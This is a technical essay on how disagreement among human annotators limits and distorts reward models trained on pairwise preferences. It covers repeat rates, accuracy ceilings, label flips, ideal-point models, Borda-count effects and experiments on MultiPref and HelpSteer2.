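Researchers can separate inconsistency from differences between people by showing annotators some pairs again without revealing their earlier choices. The repeat rate, r, is the share of repeated pairs on which a person makes the same choice both times.

Suppose each annotator picks version A of a given pair with some personal probability q. Two different annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of their q values. One annotator repeats a choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging over annotators and pairs gives

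r − a = 2 × the average variance of q between annotators.

The disagreement rate therefore splits into two parts:

1 − a = (1 − r) + (r − a).

Disagreement comes from inconsistency within each person and from lasting differences between people, whether in taste or in how they understand the task. Suppose everyone wavers between two versions of a portrait, choosing the lightly smoothed one 60% of the time and the strongly smoothed one 40% of the time. The chance that two people agree (a) and the chance that one person gives the same answer twice (r) are both 0.52, so all the disagreement is inconsistency. If instead 60% of people always choose the lightly smoothed version and 40% always choose the strongly smoothed one, a is still 0.52 but r is 1, so all the disagreement is between people.

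Hönekopp's face ratings imply that someone choosing the more attractive of two faces would make the same choice again about 77% of the time, and that two people would agree about 63% of the time. Of the 37% disagreement, 23 percentage points then come from people's inconsistency and 14 from lasting differences between them. For faces of middling attractiveness, the figures are 28 and 19 points.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden.

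| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs, even though the answers responded to questions from their own chatbot histories. But the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall consistency rate is roughly 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the 75 judgments come from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but could be chance. Participants could also call two answers "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie rather than to the other answer.

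In a repeat test, people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and so will people who habitually click on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two texts were, guarded against both problems by waiting a substantial time before each repeat and reversing the order of the texts. It also included pairs of identical texts to catch inattentive annotators. Annotators gave these pairs the expected top score for similarity in 46 of 48 cases.

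Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their annotators to explain their choices on the 106 pairs with the most disagreement, and let them change their answers. The annotators kept 92.7% of their choices, which suggests that few of the original choices were careless mistakes. They could see their earlier choices, however, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would make the same choice again without that reminder.

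Zhu and colleagues tried to tell inconsistency from lasting differences without repeated judgments by looking for cycles, in which different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Factions with incompatible tastes can produce cycles, and random rankings would produce them in about 21% of the study's four-design sets. The researchers found cycles in only 6% to 15% of the sets, depending on the criterion, and concluded that the designers shared a weak common order, with some individual noise.

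Annotators can have strong and lasting differences in taste even when the cycle rate is low. Suppose they differ only in how much skin smoothing they consider ideal, and each prefers whichever version is closer to that amount. If the number of annotators is odd, their majority votes never form a cycle, however far apart their ideals are.

### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict the choice of an unidentified annotator. The highest accuracy a model can reach is called the accuracy ceiling. If 60% of people prefer the more lightly smoothed of two portraits, the best strategy is to predict that choice for everyone, so the accuracy ceiling for that pair is 60%.

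We can estimate the ceiling from the agreement rate. Let m be the vote share of the more popular version, so that m is also the best possible accuracy on that pair. The agreement rate on the pair is

m² + (1 − m)² = m − (1 − m)(2m − 1).

The subtracted term is never negative, so agreement can't exceed m. The average agreement rate is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling. For the upper bound, we solve the equation for m, which gives m = 0.5 + √((agreement − 0.5)/2). This curve flattens as agreement rises, so for a given average agreement rate, the average of m is highest when all the pairs are equally disputed. Together,

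a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ 0.5 + √((a − 0.5)/2).

With a = 0.624, the ceiling is between 62.4% and 74.9%. The two imaginary datasets above are at the two ends of this range. Peng and colleagues (2026) report enough detail to narrow the range for the real app screens. Slight preferences matched the majority 66.9% of the time and strong ones 77.7%, for an average of about 69.5% when weighted by how common each was. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because each annotator's own vote helped to form the majority.

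The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- Annotators must choose one of the two versions, without ties.
- They choose independently of one another.
- They come from the same population as the people whose choices the model will predict.
- The agreement rate is accurate, although in practice it has its own sampling error.

The ceiling also applies only when a model is tested against individual people's choices. A model tested on majority labels could in principle score 100%, even on pairs that split people 51 to 49.

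*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses a more general version of the upper formula to estimate how reliable annotators are. It assumes that each item has a correct answer and that all annotators are equally likely to choose it. With three possible labels and an agreement rate of 71.7%, the estimated accuracy of each annotator is 83.9%. Portrait retouching has no correct answer, but with two options the formula still applies when every pair is equally disputed.

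A model can match an annotator more often than two annotators match each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. If every annotator chooses light smoothing 75% of the time, two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts light smoothing is right 75% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore not a ceiling on model accuracy, though researchers often treat it as one. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about weighted kappa between essay graders.

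The ceiling can also be set too high. In Zhu and colleagues' data, five designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. This implies an agreement rate of 57.6% and a ceiling of at most 69.5%, but they report a ceiling of 74.1%. They describe this figure as one designer's accuracy at matching the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, and with ties counted as half right, the figure falls to about 60%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, calculating the ceiling from one and testing it on the other.

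A model that is given the annotator's identity can exceed the accuracy ceiling for unidentified annotators. If half of all people always choose light smoothing and the other half always choose strong smoothing, no model can predict an unidentified person's choice with more than 50% accuracy, but a model given each person's preference can reach 100%. When annotators are identified, the same bounds apply with the repeat rate r in place of a, because only the annotators' own inconsistency still limits accuracy.

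*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. By these bounds, a model that knew each user's taste perfectly could reach between 73.9% and 84.6%, so there may be much more room to improve than this comparison suggests.

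## Why does disagreement blur the decision boundary?

Disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy and also changes the rewards it learns. The slope near the decision boundary can be shallow, so the reward gap stays small even for pairs some distance from the boundary. Noisy labels can also leave the boundary's location uncertain. Or there may be no single boundary, because annotators with different tastes draw it in different places.

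Collecting more labels only helps locate the decision boundary. With unlimited votes, a developer would know exactly where the votes split evenly, but the vote share would still change just as gradually around that point, and people's tastes would differ just as much.

### A shallow slope

Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer retouch A to retouch B, and that the model learns from all their votes. If the reward gap is d = r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

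loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, or

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) uses the same loss with soft labels, which are training targets between 0 and 1. It treats each annotator as a random draw from the population, so the expected value of one vote is the population's vote share. On that assumption, training on separate votes leads to the same reward gap as training on the vote share if there is enough data.

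| Votes | Vote share of A | Best reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 9–1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 5–0 | 100% | No finite value |

If the network's scores are off by a few tenths, the predicted winner can change when the gap is 0.41, but not when it is 2.20. Suppose the gap d grows in proportion to some visible difference x between the retouches, so that d = bx. The model then predicts a vote between 40% and 60% wherever x is within 0.41/b of the boundary. If disagreement halves b, this uncertain zone becomes twice as wide, but its centre doesn't move.

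The small gap accurately describes a 60–40 population. Disagreement also sets the scale of the rewards. If every vote were unanimous and the model ranked every pair correctly, scaling up all the rewards would always reduce the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that the loss may have no minimum, and adds a penalty on large rewards to guarantee one. Dissenting votes have a similar effect, because they make the loss rise when the gap is too large.

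Sun and colleagues show that an error in the estimated vote share p becomes an error in the reward gap multiplied by about 1/(p(1 − p)). An error of one percentage point changes the gap by about 0.04 when the vote is evenly split, but by 0.21 when it is 95 to 5. The size of the gap is therefore hard to estimate when the vote is nearly unanimous, even though the winner is clear. An even split gives a better estimate of the gap but makes the winner harder to establish. With five votes and a true share of 60%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.91, more than twice the gap itself.

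### An uncertain location

Suppose that annotators' considered choices would put the boundary in a definite place, but that they sometimes click on the wrong retouch. If each label flips with probability e, the recorded vote share is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this relation for classifiers in general. As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the recorded share is on the same side of 50% as the true share, so the flips don't move the boundary. But they multiply the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, while the sampling error of a share based on n votes stays at roughly 1/(2√n). It therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes to tell equally clearly which side of 50% the share is on.

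The table applies this to a pair where 60% of people truly prefer A. The last column gives approximately how many votes are needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks A.

| Flip rate | Recorded share of A | Labels needed, relative to no flips | Votes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 | 65 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 | 103 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 | 185 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.3 | 420 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 1,690 |

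A reward model can learn from many similar portraits, so it doesn't need 65 votes on every pair, but flipped votes still multiply the total number of votes needed by about the same factor.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generating model on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper corrects the DPO loss for flips and proves that the remaining error is at most of order (1/(1 − 2e)) · √(k/n), where k is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant as e rises requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as with no flips. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and that the model has a simple log-linear form, so it is a guide to how the number of labels needed grows rather than a forecast for a real network.

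Flips also distort the size of the gaps. At a flip rate of 20%, even a preference that everyone shares appears as an 80–20 vote, so no gap inferred from the votes can exceed 1.39. Suppose that A's true reward is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. After flips, the inferred gap is 0.99 for both A over B and B over C, but only 1.32 for A over C. The recorded votes therefore no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even though the true preferences do.

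Flip rates probably vary from pair to pair. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. Menon and colleagues prove that this variation alone doesn't move the boundary. Their proof assumes that each flip rate is below one half and equal in both directions, and that the model is flexible enough to fit every pair.

If flips are more common in one direction, the boundary can move. Suppose a small phone screen hides skin texture, so 30% of votes that should go to light smoothing go to strong smoothing, while only 10% of votes that should go to strong smoothing go to light. If p is the true support for light smoothing, its recorded share is 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p), which reaches 50% only when p is two thirds. Strong smoothing then wins every pair on which true support for light smoothing is below that level. The same thing happens if the annotators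 who like light smoothing are more careless than the others. If carelessness is unrelated to taste, the boundary stays in place but is harder to find.

A model that is too simple can also put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose it applies one rule to all portraits, half of them full-length shots and half close-ups. Light smoothing has 70% support in the full-length shots and 35% in the close-ups, for an average of 52.5%, so the model scores light smoothing higher. If annotators mislabel 20% of the full-length shots, where skin is hard to see, the recorded support for light smoothing in those shots falls to 62%. The average drops to 48.5%, and the model scores strong smoothing higher for every portrait.

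Estimating the flip rate in real data is difficult. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five text datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in one dataset, but 48% in SHP and 39% in HH-RLHF, a collection of choices between chatbot answers. These percentages can't simply be rates of random flipping. If annotators had flipped 39% of HH-RLHF's labels at random, no model could match more than 61% of held-out choices, but a reward model trained by Siththaranjan and colleagues matched 72.6% in the half of the dataset about helpfulness. Some flagged labels may be minority opinions. Pan and colleagues also treat each answer separately, so the program may have flagged good answers that lost to better ones.

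### No single boundary

Even careful annotators can have different boundaries. The psychologist Clyde Coombs described this with his unfolding model, which *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* analyses mathematically. In the model, every option has a position on a line, such as its amount of skin smoothing from 0 to 1, and each person prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal point.

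If two retouches have smoothing levels x and y, with x below y, a person prefers x when their ideal point is below the midpoint (x + y)/2. Each person's decision boundary therefore consists of the pairs whose midpoint equals their ideal point. Two people with ideal points of 0.3 and 0.5 disagree about every pair with a midpoint between those values and agree about all others.

Now suppose that people's ideal points follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. The share of people who prefer the lighter retouch is

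P(lighter preferred) = Φ((midpoint − 0.5) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For retouches at 0.4 and 0.7, the midpoint is 0.55. If s is 0.05, 84% of people prefer the lighter one, but if s is 0.20, only 60% do.

Votes fall between 40% and 60% when the midpoint is within 0.253s of the mean. The width of this band is proportional to s, the spread in taste, growing from about 0.025 when s is 0.05 to 0.101 when s is 0.20. The pooled vote share therefore changes gradually as the midpoint moves, even though nobody in this model hesitates or makes mistakes.

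One score can predict the majority's choice on every pair here, since the majority always prefers the retouch closer to 0.5. *As you like it* (2018) points out that in an ideal-point model, too much of a feature can be as undesirable as too little, so the score has to rise up to 0.5 and fall beyond it.

Predicting the vote shares is harder. If s is 0.05, the model implies that almost everyone prefers a smoothing level of 0.31 to one of 0.30, but hardly anyone could see the difference, so real annotators would guess. Later versions of the model therefore add random error. *PAL* (2024), which proposes ideal points as an alternative to Bradley–Terry, describes choices as easier and less noisy when the two options differ more in their distance from the ideal.

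The conflict is greater when annotators form two camps. In this example, half of the annotators have an ideal smoothing level of 0.2 and the other half have an ideal of 0.8, and they all compare levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 in pairs. The last column gives the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model when all three pairs are equally common.

| Pair | Choice of the 0.2 camp | Choice of the 0.8 camp | Actual vote | Predicted vote |
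|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 50% for 0.6 | 68% for 0.6 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% for 0.2 | 68% for 0.2 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% for 0.2 | 82% for 0.2 |

Annotators split evenly between levels 0 and 0.6, and between 0.6 and 0.2, so a single score would have to give all three levels the same reward. But every annotator prefers 0.2 to 0, which requires a large gap between those two rewards. The best compromise is −0.76 for level 0, 0 for level 0.6 and 0.76 for level 0.2. With these rewards, the model predicts a clear winner in both evenly split pairs and some dissent in the unanimous pair. More votes wouldn't change these predictions.

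All of this follows from the assumed ideal points, not from data on how people judge portraits. A direct test would show the same people every pair from a series of retouches that differ only in smoothing. If the model is right, each person should choose the heavier retouch when the pair's midpoint is below a certain level of smoothing and the lighter one when it is above, with some errors near that level. A quicker check would be to have people rank three levels of smoothing. The model allows only four of the six possible rankings because nobody should put the middle level last, whereas random rankings would put it last a third of the time. The rankings that Wang and colleagues collected are less suitable because expert retouches can differ in more than one quality.

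Pooled pairwise votes often can't show which camps of annotators exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that hidden types of annotators can't be identified from pairwise preferences alone, and that rankings of at least three outputs are necessary. Suppose half of the annotators rank three retouches A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The pairwise votes are identical in both cases, even though nobody ranks B last in the first case and nobody ranks A last in the second.

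### The Borda count

A reward model has to learn one score for each output even when no score fits everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, which is an output's average vote share against the other candidates.

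Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, at the lowest loss, an output with a higher average vote share must have a higher reward. At that point, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output's reward is zero, so the output's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual vote share. The average predicted chance rises with the output's reward, so a higher vote share requires a higher reward.

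*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. The example works just as well with three smoothing levels. Two people rank medium smoothing first, then light, then heavy. The other three rank heavy first, then medium, then light. The table shows how many votes each level gets against each of the others.

| Smoothing | Against light | Against medium | Against heavy | Total |
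|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | – | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | – | 2 | 7 |
| Heavy | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Three out of five people prefer heavy smoothing to the other two options, but the reward model gives medium smoothing the highest reward. The fitted reward gap between medium and heavy is about 0.31, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer medium to heavy, when only 40% do. The decision boundary is therefore on the wrong side of this pair, even with perfect labels.

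Without the light version, the model would be trained only on the 3–2 vote for heavy smoothing and would rank heavy and medium correctly. The reward order of two retouches can therefore depend on which other retouches the developer included. If pairs are drawn at random from the candidates, medium overtakes heavy once light versions make up more than a fifth of the candidates. Halpern and colleagues warn of a similar problem with near-duplicates. An editing model that produces many almost identical light versions could change the rewards of the other versions even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

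Ranking medium first is not necessarily a mistake. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones, though critics object that it can favour bland ones. In the example, medium smoothing is nobody's last choice, while heavy smoothing is the last choice of two people. But Borda doesn't always choose the middle. If the candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Borda count for the camps with ideals of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.6 at each ideal, 0.5 at every level from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.3 at either end, so the learned reward would have two equal peaks.

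The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not see information about a grant for poorer students. Showing it would inconvenience the majority only a little and help the minority a great deal, but most users vote against it. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone.

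They also find that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks outputs correctly by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every output. Ordinary inconsistency might meet this requirement, but differences in ideal points don't, because they make some smoothing levels more appealing and others less.

In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's benefit from an option equalled its value. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin toss made the benefit either twice the value or nothing. The average benefit therefore rose steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count, calculated from these rules, fell from 0.9 to 0.45 at a value of 0.8. The rewards the model learned closely followed the Borda count.

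Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely, and a model that can give each output any reward. A real network is trained on few comparisons of each portrait and shares parameters across portraits, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly. The issue also arises in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO's implicit rewards rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count.

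### False sharpness from majority labels

Majority labels make the slope too steep instead of too shallow. They record a 3–2 vote as a certain win, so the reward gap that best fits that pair alone rises from 0.41 to infinity. In practice, the gap stays finite because the majority happens to go the other way on some similar pairs. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn from many similar pairs on which 60% of the population prefer A.

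| Votes per pair | Pairs with majority label A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 9 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 19 | 81% | 1.48 |

With one vote per pair, the reward gap the model learns is right on average. If a developer collects 19 votes per pair and keeps only the winner, the gap is more than three times too large. The model then predicts that 81% of people prefer A, when 81% is the chance that a panel of 19 would choose A.

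*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the general pattern for logistic regression. With m annotators per example, majority labels make the fitted slope too steep by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, while training on every label recovers the correct slope. The boundary stays in the right place, but the model is too confident on both sides of it. Majority labels also lose information about where the boundary is. When m is large, they are unpredictable only for examples very close to the boundary, and only those examples help to locate it, so the variance of the estimated boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, compared with 1/m when training on every label.

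Cheng and colleagues also found that majority labels have an advantage when the model's formula for annotators' errors is wrong. In that case, extra votes per example eventually stop improving the estimate based on all labels but continue to improve the one based on majority labels. However, their theory assumes that all annotators share one underlying boundary and differ only in their errors.

When tastes differ, majority labels can completely erase a minority's preferences. If ideal points are normally distributed and there are enough votes, the majority label depends only on whether the midpoint between two outputs is above or below the average ideal, so the labels are the same whether the spread of taste is 0.05 or 0.20. Halpern and colleagues note that taking majorities first also replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head votes they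 win. In the five-person example, this puts heavy smoothing first, as most of the five would want. But if 55% of annotators have an ideal of 0.2 and 45% have an ideal of 0.8, large panels side with the larger group on every disputed pair, and the reward model learns that group's taste as if everyone shared it.

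## What do reward models learn from disputed pairs?

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should give almost equal rewards to two outputs that split annotators evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do this, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two text datasets whose disputed pairs they had studied.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and trained separate reward models on each dataset. One version learned from majority labels. Another learned from every annotator's label as a separate training example, so the same pair could appear several times with conflicting labels. They then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, grouped by how people had voted:

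- On agreed pairs, nobody rejected the majority's choice, though some annotators may have called the pair a tie.
- On tied pairs, most annotators saw no difference in quality.
- On disputed pairs, annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference.
- On strongly disputed pairs, a subset of the disputed ones, each answer had at least one annotator who found it significantly better. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

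For each pair, Zhang and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to the response it scored higher. This probability measures how decisive the model is, whether or not it is right, and can't fall below 50%. The table shows the averages for the Bradley–Terry models.

| Dataset | Training labels | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref | Every vote | 67% | 58% |
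| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2 | Every vote | 72% | 63% |

The models were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every vote. Zhang and colleagues found a similar, though weaker, pattern in a regression model, which learns to predict the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2 instead of the winner. When they trained it on aggregated scores, its predictions for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs, 1.34 on strongly disputed pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap on disputed pairs was therefore halfway between the gaps on ties and agreed pairs. But the gap should have been smallest where people disagreed most strongly, and it was larger there than on disputed pairs in general.

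Larger reward models also clearly favoured one response, even in tied pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, which has 27 billion parameters, gave the response it scored higher an average preference probability of 76% on tied MultiPref pairs, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed.

Some of this decisiveness comes from the way it is measured. Suppose a model's reward gaps on tied pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring response would still get 67% on average, because the measure treats a gap of −1 the same as a gap of +1. Comparing disputed pairs with agreed pairs is therefore more informative than looking at how far either is from 50%.

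### Does a small gap reveal a dispute?

If disagreement shrinks the reward gap, a developer could find disputed pairs by looking for small gaps, without paying for more votes. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen comparison pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

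| Model | Training labels | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Majority | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry | Every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression | Majority | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression | Every vote | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Accuracy is the share of individual annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly. All the models were more accurate than chance, but none could identify disputed pairs from the gap.

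Every AUROC is below 0.5, which would mean that disputed pairs tend to have larger gaps than other pairs. But if the test sets had the same share of strongly disputed pairs as the full datasets, they contained only about 55 from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2. The standard error is then about 0.04, so the scores are consistent with chance or with a very weak signal in either direction.

The result also depends on which pairs the disputed ones are compared with. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as agreed preferences wrongly identified as disputes, but don't specify whether the comparison group includes ties and milder disputes. Ties have small gaps, so including them would lower the AUROC. For example, suppose a disputed pair has the smaller gap 52% of the time against an agreed pair but only 35% of the time against a tie. If a fifth of the comparison pairs are ties, the AUROC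 is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.49. Including ties could therefore hide a slight ability to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones, though probably not a useful one.

A large score gap isn't a reliable sign of a clear winner either. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with an established winner. The model scored the worse answer higher in 433 pairs, by an average of 3.83, a gap that corresponds to 98% confidence in the worse answer.

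Their own model learns from graded labels, such as "slightly better". It made 282 errors with an average reward gap of 0.50, which they interpret as better calibration. Part of the difference could come from scale, because their method also learns the thresholds between grades and penalises large thresholds. Halving all the rewards and thresholds would halve these gaps without changing which pairs the model gets wrong.

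### Why the theory and the experiment differ

The theory seems to hold on average. In MultiPref, training on every vote instead of majority labels lowered the average prediction from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Converted back into reward gaps, these averages roughly halve in both groups. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found smaller gaps when they trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares. So dissenting votes shrink the gaps on agreed pairs too, instead of mainly on disputed ones.

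The smaller gaps can still be useful. Fang and colleagues tested models on a separate benchmark of human preferences using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the model scored 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. After training on HelpSteer3, the scores were 0.267 and 0.285. Vote shares gave better probabilities in both cases, but only the MultiPref model trained with vote shares did better than always predicting 50%.

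One possible reason the gap doesn't identify disputes is that each pair has only three to five votes. With four votes, an evenly divided population would produce a unanimous result one time in eight, and a pair that 90% of people agree on would get at least one dissenting vote about a third of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate cyberbullying, makes the same point about five labels per comment. Even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of annotators would split couldn't match the sampled labels exactly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes that in a hate-speech dataset with three labels per post, a 2–1 split might mean only that one person misread the post.

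But sampling can't explain a score near 0.5. Suppose 90% of people agree on half the pairs and 60% agree on the rest, each pair gets four votes, and we call a pair disputed whenever its votes aren't unanimous. With so few votes, a model that knew the true vote shares would have an AUROC of about 0.76, which is well below 1 but far above chance. Zhang and colleagues also built a different kind of reward model, which predicts a spread of opinion, and it reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, so the real data did contain some signal about which pairs were disputed.

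More likely, the models generalise from features that don't distinguish disputes from agreement. The theory describes a model that can fit every pair separately, but on a held-out pair, a real network can only apply what it learned from pairs that look similar. Suppose half of the portraits in a dataset are for passports and half are for parties. Everyone prefers light smoothing for the passport photos, but people split evenly over the party photos. If the network can't tell what a portrait is for, its best prediction is 75% for light smoothing on every portrait. The corresponding gap of 1.10 matches the average vote but is the same for every pair, so it can't identify the disputed half, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

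Disputed pairs may even have larger gaps than average, because people are unlikely to have strong and opposite preferences about two nearly identical answers. The long and short answers about the necklaces, for example, differ in ways a network can easily detect. If longer answers usually win, the network will predict a clear win for the longer one, even when annotators are divided over length.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their experiments supports it. They prompted a general-purpose language model to compare the same answers and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73% of agreed pairs, 74% of disputed pairs and 76% of strongly disputed pairs, but for only 43% of pairs that annotators had rated as ties. They hadn't trained this model on the annotators' votes, yet it also favoured one answer in most disputed pairs,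 which suggests that the Bradley–Terry loss isn't the only cause. The answers in disputed pairs seem to differ visibly from each other, as they do in agreed pairs.

The judge's results also show why a single gap is a poor measure of disagreement. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of zero to two retouches that everyone finds equally good, and also to two that half the annotators love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed repeated ratings in two datasets, including HelpSteer2's disputed pairs, and found that annotators often split into clusters or opposing camps instead of differing slightly around an average.

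### What random labels do

Researchers often corrupt good labels to test how bad labels affect reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2 labels on a seven-point scale, from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). They replaced a fixed share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained their graded-label model (based on Llama-3.1-8B) on the result, and tested it on two benchmarks with uncorrupted labels.

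The second column of the table shows how often the replacement reverses the winner. If the original label favored one answer, a random replacement favors the same answer with probability 3/7, the other answer with 3/7, and neither with 1/7.

| Labels replaced | Winners reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
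| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The model kept most of its accuracy when half the labels were random, but more than 70% of the winners were still correct. Excluding the new ties, about 23% of the labels were flipped. By the formula for random flips, that is like losing roughly 70% of the labels, which a pretrained model can apparently tolerate.

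The individual scores are not very precise. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, accuracy was higher with 75% random labels (0.724) than with 50% (0.619), so the overall decline is more reliable than the difference between two neighbouring rows.

In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved labels one level up or down. Shifting every label still gave a RewardBench accuracy of 0.846, about the same as with the original labels. They think the learned thresholds absorbed the errors. A simpler explanation is that a one-level shift can create or remove a tie but can't reverse a preference. For example, "slightly better" can become a tie, but not "slightly worse". Together, the two experiments suggest that errors about which response is better do much more harm than errors about the margin.

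Random corruption is a poor substitute for differences in taste because random errors fall on all kinds of pairs, whereas taste divides people over particular ones. For example, 25% of the votes in a portrait dataset might go against the more popular retouch. If these votes are random flips of a unanimous preference, the best reward gap is 1.10 on every pair. The same 25% could also arise if everyone agreed on half the pairs, which differ in stray hairs, and split evenly on the other half, which differ in smoothing. The best gap would then be very large for the stray hairs and zero for the smoothing.

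Random errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but an annotator who likes porcelain skin biases the rewards in the same direction on every portrait. Hiring more annotators with the same taste strengthens that bias.

Finally, the benchmarks have right answers, so when Afsharrad and colleagues randomise labels, accuracy shows how well the model recovers from the damage. But if 40% of people prefer strong smoothing, their votes are real preferences, and a model that learns to ignore them isn't correcting errors.

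### Estimates of noise in public datasets

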